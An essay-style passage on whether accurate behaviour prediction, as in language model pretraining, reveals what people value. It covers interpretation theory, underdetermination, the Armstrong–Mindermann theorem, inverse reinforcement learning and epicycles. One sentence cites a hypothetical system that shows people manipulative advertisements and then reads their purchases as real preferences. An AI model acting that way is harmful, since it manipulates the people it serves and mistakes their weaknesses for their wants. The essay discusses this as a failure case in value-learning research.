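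A claim about what someone wants doesn't predict what they will do until someone adds a claim about what they believe. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben picks up a can of anchovies in a store. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. An observer who was sure that Ben wanted tuna can keep that view by supposing that he misread the label.

Information about Ben from other sources can help. De Font-Reaulx recommends Bayesian theory of mind, which starts with probabilities for what a person wants and believes and updates them when the person acts. Suppose that people who want anchovies pick them up 95 percent of the time, and that people who want tuna pick up anchovies by mistake 5 percent of the time. If an observer first thought Ben was equally likely to want either one, seeing him pick up anchovies should make the observer 95 percent confident that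 he wants them. An observer who started at 1 percent, knowing that Ben hates anchovies, should be only 16 percent confident.

Both observers saw the same choice. They could check their starting probabilities and the rate of mistakes against Ben's earlier shopping, but for each earlier choice they would again have to ask whether he took what he wanted.

People readily consider both kinds of explanation. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants saw where someone went to eat and wrote down why. They were not told what the person preferred or assured that the person's beliefs were accurate. They cited preferences and false beliefs more often than inconsistency over time, such as giving in to temptation. A computer model that weighed the same possibilities ranked the explanations similarly.

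### Interpreting a speaker

If an observer asks Ben what he wants, his answer is evidence about his wants only if the observer knows what his words mean and whether he is sincere.

Quine examined an extreme version of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. Quine argued that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

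The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a more everyday example. Two friends watch a ketch sail past, and one of them admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the smaller mast, or may use "yawl" to mean ketch. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that a speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, and to choose the interpretation that best fits this assumption.

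David Lewis applied charity to desires as well. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behavior rational. Another, charity, is that an interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which for Lewis are roughly those the interpreter would have had in Karl's place.

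Charity can support two interpretations of Ben's behavior. An interpreter who assumes that Ben's beliefs are accurate will conclude that he wants anchovies. An interpreter who hates anchovies and assumes that Ben's desires are reasonable will conclude that Ben misread the label. Choosing between these interpretations requires a normative assumption about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, and behavior alone cannot supply it.

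Some philosophers hold interpretationism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes as the view that people have beliefs and desires if their words and actions are suitably interpretable as rational given those beliefs and desires. On this view, there is nothing more to having a desire than being interpretable in this way, so values would not be hidden behind behavior. If two interpretations fitted everything Ben ever did and said, and satisfied every principle of interpretation equally well, there would be no fact about which one was right.

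Interpretationism supports the argument from prediction to values less than it might seem. A perfect predictor of behavior would have all the evidence an interpreter needs, but it need not have interpreted any of it. The same is true of Wentworth's simulation of every molecule in a group of people.

Interpretationists also disagree about what the evidence includes. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, Williams (2023) counts how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experiences feel among the facts that make an interpretation correct. If that is right, two people could behave identically and still want different things.

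### Possible rivals and reasonable ones

Many philosophers think underdetermination is much less of a threat than Quine suggested. Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that writers who draw dramatic conclusions from it prove a weak claim and then rely on a strong one. The weak claim is that for any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many incompatible theories entail that evidence. Laudan accepts this, but points out that it shows only the limits of deductive logic. The strong claim is that the evidence supports all rival theories equally well, which would make it as reasonable to believe the earth is flat as to believe it is round.

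A claim between these two is that every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well. Laudan considers this an open question. Even if the claim is true, the evidence may still rule out most alternatives.

Laudan also distinguishes four relations that Quine conflates. A theory can be compatible with the evidence, entail it, explain it or be supported by it. Anyone can make a theory compatible with an awkward observation by dropping the assumptions that led to the wrong prediction, but those assumptions usually helped to explain other things too. Quine showed that people can hold on to any belief "come what may", but Laudan argues that Quine never showed that doing so would be reasonable.

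Stanford thinks Laudan dismisses Quine's argument too quickly. The principles of good reasoning that Laudan appeals to are beliefs too, so on Quine's view they can be revised like any others.

Laudan's warning applies to values. There are several accounts of the wallet results, but that does not make them all equally good. For example, if recipients enjoyed writing to strangers, the amount of cash should have made no difference. The anchovies example also does not show that nobody can ever know what Ben wants.

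However, even the weak claim is a problem for the argument from prediction to values. The argument's third premise is that accurate prediction requires representing the main causes of behavior. A single way of predicting equally well without representing them would refute that premise, even if it would be unreasonable for a scientist to believe the corresponding account. Laudan's reply is more useful to someone who claims only that a good predictor probably represents those causes.

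Many philosophers, including Philip Kitcher, also want to see an actual rival theory before judging whether it should weaken anyone's confidence. They note that the convincing examples of theories with identical predictions all come from highly mathematical parts of science. But serious rival explanations of what people do are common. Tulodziecki observes, for example, that the motive for a crime can remain underdetermined even after a thorough investigation. Later evidence would probably settle most such cases, but asking for a rival does little to protect claims about what people value, because one is often available.

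### Evidence from elsewhere

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave another reply in a 1991 paper, arguing that two theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones later, because scientists develop new instruments and revise the auxiliary assumptions they use to derive predictions. This applies to theories about people too. A camera that tracked Ben's eyes could show whether he read the label, and Hung and colleagues' finding about WeChat made a low rate of emailing in China weaker evidence of dishonesty.

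Defenders of underdetermination reply that new rivals can replace the old ones, so there is always at least one.

Laudan and Leplin also denied that theories with the same observable consequences must have equal support. In *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, Singh (2022) describes their example of continental drift. The theory implies both that the climate of every region was once very different and that old iron-bearing rocks line up differently with the earth's magnetic pole than newer ones do. Evidence from the rocks supports the theory, and so supports the claim about past climates, even though that claim alone implies nothing about magnetism.

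Conversely, a theory can entail an observation without gaining any support from it. Suppose someone proposes that reading scripture brings on puberty, and has a thousand boys read it from the age of seven. All of them reach puberty by sixteen, as the theory predicts, but they would have done so without the reading.

Tulodziecki considers these arguments powerful but reports an objection from Samir Okasha, who argues that they rest on incompatible principles of confirmation. If evidence for one consequence of a theory always supported the theory, and evidence for a theory always supported its other consequences, any observation could support any claim. For example, seeing a black crow would support the theory that this crow is black and the moon is made of cheese, and therefore the claim about the moon. So evidence for one part of a theory supports another part only if the theory really connects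 them, as continental drift connects climate and magnetism.

Values are often connected in this way. De Font-Reaulx argues that people value many things because of what they expect those things to lead to, so an observer can infer some values from others. The value of an outcome o is the value it has in itself, r(o), plus the difference the person expects it to make to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

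Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −100 to having the flu and 0 to avoiding it, and believes a vaccine would lower her risk from 20 to 5 percent. If being vaccinated has no value for her in itself, its total value is −5 − (−20) = 15. An observer who knows what she thinks about the flu and the vaccine can predict that she will want the shot. Conversely, someone who sees her get it can infer that she wants to avoid the flu. By the same reasoning, de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a complete stranger, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom.

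These inferences still depend on assumptions about belief. If Miriam thought the vaccine was useless and got it only to please her doctor, her choice would not be evidence that she wanted to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx also describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. Indirect evidence can make some accounts of a person much more plausible than others, but it does not remove the problem Duhem described.

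A scientist can prefer one of two theories that make the same predictions because it fits better with other knowledge. In language model pretraining, however, two versions of a network that give the same probabilities have the same prediction loss, even if only one of them works by tracking what people want.

Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, criticizes arguments for underdetermination for assuming a similarly crude standard, on which evidence confirms two theories equally whenever both entail it. This is a good criticism of an account of scientific reasoning, but the prediction loss does work much like that standard. The training text contains much indirect evidence about people, and the network's design makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Both may favor a model that tracks what people want, but the loss alone does not guarantee it.

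### Rivals that may be the same theory

Norton also objects to the use of examples such as Newton's universe at rest and in motion. If a proof that two theories have the same observable consequences is short enough to fit in a journal article, the theories must have very similar structures, so they may be one theory in different words. Any structure that appears in only one of them is unnecessary for the predictions and probably corresponds to nothing in the physical world. Physicists now treat Newton's state of absolute rest this way.

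*Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* argues that two theories with the same purely observational consequences must also agree on many claims about unobservable things.

Norton objects to more fanciful rivals on different grounds. Suppose someone holds that the world began in 4004 BC, complete with the fossils that an ancient earth would have left. This person has to use ordinary geology to work out which fossils to expect, and then deny the history that geology describes. The fossils are good evidence for that history, and they give no reason to prefer 4004 BC to 8008 BC.

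This objection also applies to values. Someone could claim that receptionists act in every way as if they cared about the owners of lost wallets, but care about nothing. To predict what the receptionists will do, this person would have to work out what caring people do and then deny that the receptionists care. The behavior is better evidence that they care than that they don't.

Norton's point about unnecessary structure applies less well here. In the formula for Boltzmann rationality, doubling all of a person's utilities and halving β leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. For one person alone, the difference may be only notation. But it could matter to someone deciding which of two people more strongly wants the last seat on a flight. Williams developed the account of desire that includes feelings partly to explain how such comparisons are possible.

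Physicists can drop absolute rest without loss because no prediction or practical decision depends on it. But people who want to help someone need to know whether that person wants a thing or is making a mistake, even if both accounts predict the same behavior, because the answer determines whether they should provide the thing or point out the mistake. A theorem about planners and rewards shows that such rival accounts exist even if we know how a person would act in every situation.

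## Why perfect prediction leaves values open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if an observer knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, that knowledge would be compatible with the person wanting anything at all. An observer who has seen Ben pick up one can of anchovies therefore can't count on more shopping trips, on their own, to reveal what he wants.

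The result applies directly to the argument that accurate prediction implies learned values, because it holds even when prediction is perfect. Centaur is often unsure or wrong about what people will choose, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer never is.

### Policies, planners and rewards

The setting comes from reinforcement learning. A person is always in some situation, chooses one of a finite number of actions, and then finds themselves in a new situation. A policy, written π, is a complete rule that gives the person's action in each situation. The reward function R scores each action in each situation, here with a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is whatever turns the reward function into behavior:

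p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's reasoning, along with their biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A perfectly rational planner would return the policy that earns the most reward in the long run, while an impatient one might return a policy that takes small rewards early and misses larger ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function. To infer what someone wants from their behavior, an observer has to find the right compatible pair.

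A policy covers situations that never happen as well as those that do. A smoker's policy includes what she would do if cigarettes cost ten times as much, what she would answer if a doctor asked whether she wanted to quit, and how she would behave after someone drugged or manipulated her. A situation can include her whole history, so the policy also allows for learning and changes of habit.

### The theorem and its proof

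Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove the theorem, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p returns π for R, as required.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. It works because the definition of a planner does not require it to be any good at obtaining reward. An observer who knows the whole policy but assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can infer what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

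Researchers already knew of milder ways in which behavior can fail to determine a person's rewards. Doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change which option they like best. Two reward functions can also lead to the same behavior in one environment, such as a town with a single restaurant, but an observer can try to tell them apart by watching the person in a town with more restaurants. Moving the person does not help when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can produce any behavior in the new town too.

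The theorem matters most to someone who wants to help. Regret is the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved that if a helper has no information about the true reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI system that knows only a person's policy is in the same position.

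### Four accounts of a smoker

Suppose Nora smokes every evening if there are cigarettes in the house. If there are none, she stays in rather than walk to the shop. The table gives four accounts of her behavior, each pairing a reward function with a planner. The reward for walking to the shop includes the cigarette she would smoke afterwards.

| Account | Cigarettes at home: smoke / don't | None at home: go to shop / stay in | Planner | Prediction |
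|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to smoke | 1 / 0 | −0.5 / 0 | Picks the higher reward | Smokes; stays in |
| Wants health but is weak-willed | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the higher reward, but always smokes if a cigarette is within reach | Smokes; stays in |
| Wants nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ignores rewards and follows two fixed habits | Smokes; stays in |
| Pursues what she least wants | −1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | Picks the lower reward | Smokes; stays in |

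If Nora wants to smoke, she smokes when there are cigarettes at home because smoking is worth 1 to her and not smoking is worth 0. When there are none, she stays in because a cigarette isn't worth the walk. If she wants to be healthy, she would rather not smoke, and gives in only when a cigarette is within reach. If she pursues what she least wants, she picks smoking at −1 over not smoking at 0 when there are cigarettes at home, and staying in at 0 over going out at 0.5 when there are none. All four accounts predict her evenings perfectly, so watching more evenings cannot help an observer choose between them.

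Asking the smoker what she wants would not settle which account is correct, because her answer is more behavior that each account can explain. Suppose she tells a friend that she wants to quit. If she is weak-willed, she is being sincere. If she wants to smoke, she may also want to please a friend who disapproves. If she wants nothing, her answer is another habit.

A helper trying to increase Nora's reward would act differently on each account. If she wants to smoke, the helper should buy cigarettes to save her the walk. If she is weak-willed, the helper should keep cigarettes out of the house. If she wants nothing, the helper's actions make no difference. If she pursues what she least wants, the helper should take the cigarette out of her hand at home, but send her to the shop when there are none in the house.

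Nobody would take the last two accounts seriously, but people do disagree about which of the first two is true of a real smoker.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle does not exclude a planner that ignores rewards, even though such a planner looks contrived.

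They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then construct three pairs that are compatible with any policy π but absurd as accounts of a person:

- The indifferent pair has a planner that always returns π and a reward function that is zero everywhere. This is the account on which Nora wants nothing.
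- The greedy pair has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever action π takes and 0 to every other action, so Nora wants to do exactly what she does.
- The anti-greedy pair reverses both parts. The planner picks the lowest immediate reward, and the action Nora takes has a reward of −1.

To see why these pairs are simple, take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R), including the one that describes the person correctly. A few extra instructions apply p to R, which gives π. A few more turn π into one of the absurd pairs. For the indifferent pair, for example, this means

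K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions. In most programming languages these are short, since picking the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop. The absurd pairs are therefore always within a few instructions of the simplest compatible pair.

Anyone can also reverse the sign of a sensible pair. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

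(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel, so the pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behavior as (p, R), even though the person it describes wants the opposite. Reversing the signs takes only a few instructions, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity. If the true account is that Nora wants to be healthy but is weak-willed, an almost equally simple account is that she wants to ruin her health and her planner works against that goal.

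These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair has a program one character long and every other pair has a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the extra instructions are short, but computer scientists haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest even when simplicity depends on running time as well as program length, because the pair takes little longer to run than the policy itself. The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone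 could get around this by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is not. Proving this would require a formal definition of "sensible", and finding that definition would already solve most of the problem.

They give several reasons for the conjecture. A sensible account has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd accounts need no such details, because people never make mistakes on the indifferent and greedy accounts, and every action is as bad as possible on the anti-greedy one. People also disagree about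 what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found that participants gave different answers about which choice was rational in a famous puzzle involving gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer what people want from their behavior.

### Would the argument also defeat physics?

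Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, accepts that the absurd pairs are simple but objects that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann combine a planner with a reward function. Physics has absurd combinations too, such as a universe that begins as an empty void, with a single law that everything that has ever happened then happens. A few instructions turn any correct physical theory into this one, so it is also close to the minimum complexity. If the simplicity of absurd pairs were enough to show that Occam's razor cannot find what people want, it would also show that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of nature.

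Kokotajlo also suggests that the sensible pair may be the simplest way to generate the policy. The indifferent pair has to contain a program for Nora's policy. If the shortest such program computes the policy from her real wants and real weaknesses, then the indifferent pair contains the sensible pair plus some extra instructions. A search that started with the shortest programs would then find the sensible pair first. A sensible account of a person is very complex, but that doesn't undermine the argument, because the person's behavior is very complex too.

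Armstrong replied that the sensible pair can be used to calculate how large a mistake the person is making in every situation, as well as to generate behavior. Its program must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both the behavior and all these mistakes. Unless a short recipe can derive the mistakes from the behavior, the sensible pair must be considerably more complex than the behavior alone. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong set out to show, because if Nora's behavior really does come from her wants and weaknesses, the shortest program for it already contains what is needed to calculate her mistakes. Armstrong allowed that a short recipe might exist, but he considered the fact that nobody has found one to be evidence against it.

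Armstrong also rejected the comparison with physics. Physicists want to predict what happens and what would happen under other conditions. With unlimited data and computing power, they could finish that job. An observer with the same data and computing power could predict everything Nora would ever do, but would still have to decide whether she was making a mistake.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Kokotajlo that very many pairs are about as complex as the sensible one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the sensible one were the simplest. In physics there is a reason to expect such a coincidence, because the universe probably runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. Shah would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behavior in a similar way.

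Kokotajlo does not believe Occam's razor is sufficient. He expects that a better theory of the brain would divide it into many components, and that people would have to debate which components an AI system should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on.

The exchange does not settle the conjecture. Kokotajlo is right that the paper's arguments mostly show that a sensible account is complex, not that it is more complex than its rivals. Shah's argument is a better reason to believe the conjecture, but it relies on a guess about how brains work.

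The reversed pair is a problem even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. A common way to formalize Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its program. If reversing the signs took five extra bits, the sensible account would be 32 times as likely as its opposite. That may be good enough to act on, but no further observation of the person could increase the margin, and a different programming language could remove it. Physicists can ignore differences that don't affect predictions, such as which objects are at absolute rest, but someone who wants to help Nora has to choose between the two accounts of her values.

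### Assuming a planner

Despite the theorem, researchers regularly infer preferences from behavior by assuming a planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work in economics and machine learning. In the largest application they know of, Google researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Most travelers know roughly how to get where they are going, so assuming that they choose sensibly does little harm.

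Even a known planner leaves many reward functions open. Suppose the observer assumes that a person follows the Boltzmann formula, with the total reward expected from each action in place of utility and β set to 1. Rawat and Rust point out that one reward function then always fits perfectly:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. If Nora smoked on 90 percent of evenings, the reward would be −0.11 for smoking and −2.30 for not smoking. The exponential in the Boltzmann formula cancels the logarithm, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the formula returns the original probabilities.

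A language model outputs such probabilities, so anyone can derive a "reward function" from an accurate predictor of behavior, and it will explain the behavior perfectly. But that function contains no information beyond the predictions.

Further assumptions can narrow the set of rewards that fit the behavior. If the observer knows what the person believes and how much they discount the future, knowing the reward for one action in each situation is enough to work out the rest. In a study of people who read novels in installments, Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on the story had a reward of zero and calculated the other rewards from that. Observing the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences also determines the rewards, up to a constant. But if an assumption about rewards is wrong, the model can fit the behavior perfectly and still have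 the wrong rewards.

All of these methods take the planner as given and narrow down the reward function, without showing that the planner is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under the standard planners, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the inferred rewards are used in the environment where they were inferred, but may not be in a new one. They also found that a slight error about how much someone discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards. This matters in practice because most methods assume that people discount at a constant rate, while experiments suggest that people put extra weight on the immediate future. An observer who ignored this would tend to conclude that Nora had weighed her health carefully and preferred the cigarettes.

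Inferring the preferences of someone who is still learning what to do is even harder. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies "no-regret" learners, whose average loss from choosing worse actions shrinks toward zero over time. An observer who assumes only this can find out which action the learner prefers in each situation, but in general can't find out how the other actions compare. Assuming that the learner follows the Boltzmann formula gives more information, because how rarely the learner chooses an action then shows how bad they think it is. But to follow the formula exactly, a learner would already have to know the value of every action.

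Some researchers try to make the assumed planner more realistic. Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings usually treat the raters' mistakes as random noise that is equally strong in every context. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead proposes lowering the rationality parameter β in contexts where cognitive biases are likely, so that those ratings count for less. This still requires a normative assumption about which influences on a rating are biases and which are reasons.

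In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and avoid it by adding a different kind of data, examples of behavior for which the rewards are already known. They train a neural network on these examples to infer rewards from new behavior. The network does not need a theory of the planner, and in robot tasks it inferred goals even from very poor demonstrations, as far as the demonstrations allowed. The method requires the new behavior to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and it requires someone to supply the correct rewards for those examples. The experimenters knew the correct rewards for the robots because they had set the tasks, but nobody has a list of correct rewards for Nora.

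### Whether text supplies the missing assumptions

Human writing contains something like such a list. Novelists describe characters who smoke against their better judgment, and people write to advice columnists about habits they wish they didn't have. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and that these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some normative assumptions to reach this agreement. A language model learns to predict text in which people apply these assumptions, so pretraining may supply the assumptions that behavior alone cannot.

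In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong considers a version of this idea. He suggests that if an AI system already understood human concepts, pointing it to a collection of psychology research and telling it to treat the research as roughly true might be enough. When a reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, he replied that it would not, but that it would come much closer than other approaches and might be refined until it worked.

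Armstrong also argues that a normative assumption can be far simpler than the values it picks out. For example, a program could search an artificial agent's code for one component that scores outcomes and another that uses the scores to choose actions. If it found both, it would report the scoring component as the agent's values. The program could be short even if the scoring component were enormous. It would not find such components in a human brain, so Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate version that works for people.

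An example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows why it can help to look inside an agent. Alice has a strong poker hand, and her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on her cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that she is probably behind. These opposite motives both explain the call. But if Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. The observer would still have to be sure that a variable labeled as the chance of winning actually represents that chance.

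Text does not give a language model this kind of access to people. It contains people's judgments about each other, and making a judgment is also behavior. If Nora's sister writes that Nora is desperate to quit, the model's loss depends on how well it predicted the sister's words, not on whether she is right. The model may predict just as accurately that a columnist in a pipe smokers' magazine would say Nora enjoys smoking and should be left alone. Anyone using these predictions to learn what Nora wants has to decide whose judgment to trust.

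The same issue came up in the exchange with Kokotajlo, where one participant suggested that an observer could rule out the absurd pairs using what people say about themselves, such as that they would be exercising if they were more rational. Armstrong answered that such a claim is a speech act, and that the observer needs an assumption to link it to what the speaker wants.

Training on text still makes the problem much smaller. An observer who knows only Nora's policy can't rule out that she is pursuing what she least wants. Hardly anyone writes such things about smokers, so a model that has learned how people explain each other's behavior will give that explanation a very low probability. Someone using the model then has to choose only among explanations that people take seriously. A short instruction about whom to believe might be enough to settle that choice, but accurate prediction does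 not provide the instruction.

### The assumptions that models have learned

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested what models assume about how people choose. They analyzed 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $10, from a dataset of about 13,000. They asked models to predict what people would choose, and the models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table compares the predictions with people's real choices and with a simple standard of rationality, taking the gamble that pays more on average.

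| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, immediate answer | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 70B, with reasoning | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate answer | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with reasoning | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

Reasoning made the models' predictions somewhat more accurate, but mostly it made the models predict more rational choices. With reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payoff, but people chose it much less consistently. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what humans had chosen.

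In a second experiment, models inferred preferences from choices. Someone picks one of several bags of candy, and the model judges how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes a particular candy. Choosing that candy over a bag with two others is stronger evidence than choosing it when there was no alternative. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, and the researchers used the results to rank the choices. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and at 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of candies. People's rankings of the candy choices correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model that assumes others choose almost rationally.

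The candy result supports the idea that language models pick up people's normative assumptions, since GPT-4o interpreted choices almost exactly as people do. But these chatbots had further training after pretraining, so the result does not show that pretraining alone was responsible. Liu and colleagues suggest that published text may make people seem more rational than they are, because editing removes many of their mistakes. They tested models from 2024 on simple, artificial choices, and newer models may behave differently, especially when the choices are more realistic.

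People share the assumption that others are nearly rational, but the gambles show that this assumption is inaccurate, because people's choices depart from rationality in systematic ways. A system that relied on it would often mistake people's weaknesses for their desires. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

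Better predictions alone would not correct the assumption. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier language model, trained on the same gambles, that predicted people's choices about as well as specialized machine-learning models. Suppose it learns that many people take $5 for certain over a 50 percent chance of $12, which is worth $6 on average. They may be making a mistake that costs them a dollar on average, or they may dislike risk and be getting what they want. The model can predict the choice perfectly without distinguishing between these explanations.

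## Epicycles: accurate models with the wrong mechanism

For about 1,400 years, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with a model in which the planets circle the Earth. Its predictions were good enough to keep it in use, but its mechanism was wrong. Critics of other theories often use "epicycles", the name for the smaller circles in that model, to describe parts that help a flexible model fit observations closely but do not correspond to the real causes. If a language model predicts people's behavior in this way, its accuracy does not show that it has learned what they value.

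### Circles on circles

Seen from Earth, a planet usually drifts eastward against the stars from night to night. Now and then it stops, moves west for weeks or months, and then turns east again. Greek astronomers wanted to explain this retrograde motion using only circles that turn at a steady speed, because they considered such motion appropriate to the heavens.

The epicycle model uses two circles. A point moves around a large circle, the deferent, which surrounds the Earth. The planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose center is that moving point. On the outer part of the epicycle, the two motions add up, so the planet moves quickly eastward. On the inner part, they oppose each other, and if the motion on the epicycle is fast enough, the planet appears to go backward.

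In the second century AD, Claudius Ptolemy of Alexandria refined the scheme in the *Almagest*. He placed the Earth slightly away from the deferent's center and added a point called the equant on the other side of the center. The epicycle's center moves at a steady speed as seen from the equant, so its speed along the deferent varies. According to *The Ptolemaic universe*, a chapter of Linton's history of astronomy, the equant gives planetary longitudes within a sixth of a degree of modern theory, even for Mars.

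### What a sum of circles can fit

An epicycle can carry another epicycle, and so on. To describe this, mathematicians write a position as a complex number, with the horizontal coordinate as its real part and the vertical coordinate as its imaginary part. A planet carried by n circles is then at

z(t) = a₁e^(ik₁t) + a₂e^(ik₂t) + … + aₙe^(ikₙt)

Each term is one circle. The number a gives its radius and starting position, and k gives its speed. If k is negative, the circle turns the other way.

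Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), proved how much such a sum can do. Take any path that a planet repeats, provided the path has no jumps and has a finite length, and choose any margin of error, however small. Some finite number of circles will then keep the planet within that margin at all times. The proof uses Fourier series, which express a repeating motion as a sum of steady rotations. Wieting (1998), in *Complex Numbers*, suggests calling the result the "Spinning Circles Theorem" and gives a recipe for finding the circles. If the motion repeats after a time of 2π, the circle that turns j times in each period is

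cⱼ = (1/2π) ∫ z(t) e^(−ijt) dt

where the integral runs over one period.

Hanson's most surprising example is a planet that moves in a square. If the planet moves at a steady speed and the first circle has a radius of 1, the second circle has a radius of 1/9 and turns three times as fast as the first, in the opposite direction. The third has a radius of 1/25 and turns five times as fast as the first, in the same direction. With two circles, the path misses each corner by about 10 percent of the distance from the center to the corner. About twenty circles reduce the error to 1 percent.

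Circles can therefore reproduce an imaginary orbit as easily as a real one. If an astronomer can add as many circles as needed, a good fit is no evidence that they exist. The reward function log π(a | s) has the same weakness, because it fits whatever a person does.

### How many circles astronomers used

In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, Gingerich (1975) calls the complicated version of the epicycle system "a latter-day myth". According to the popular story, medieval astronomers added epicycles whenever their predictions failed, until the system became unmanageable. A 1960s edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* claimed that each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century.

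Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which astronomers used from the thirteenth century onward, and found that they used one epicycle each for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, with almost all of Ptolemy's original numbers. He then calculated daily planetary positions from the tables, spanning three centuries. These closely matched the predictions of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful publisher of such forecasts in the early sixteenth century. Stoeffler would surely have used a better version with more epicycles if one had been available.

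Copernicus put the Sun near the center in 1543, but he did not reduce the number of circles. Counting only those that determine longitude, Gingerich finds 18 in Copernicus's system and 15 in Ptolemy's. The predictions did not improve either, and errors for Mars reached about 5 degrees both before and after Copernicus. When the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe compared both kinds of tables with the sky on May 1, 1564, Ptolemy's system was closer for Venus and Saturn, and Copernicus's for Mars and Jupiter, according to figures in Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*. Both systems also placed Mars badly wrong for a few weeks every 32 years, and Gingerich notes elsewhere that apparently nobody noticed for centuries.

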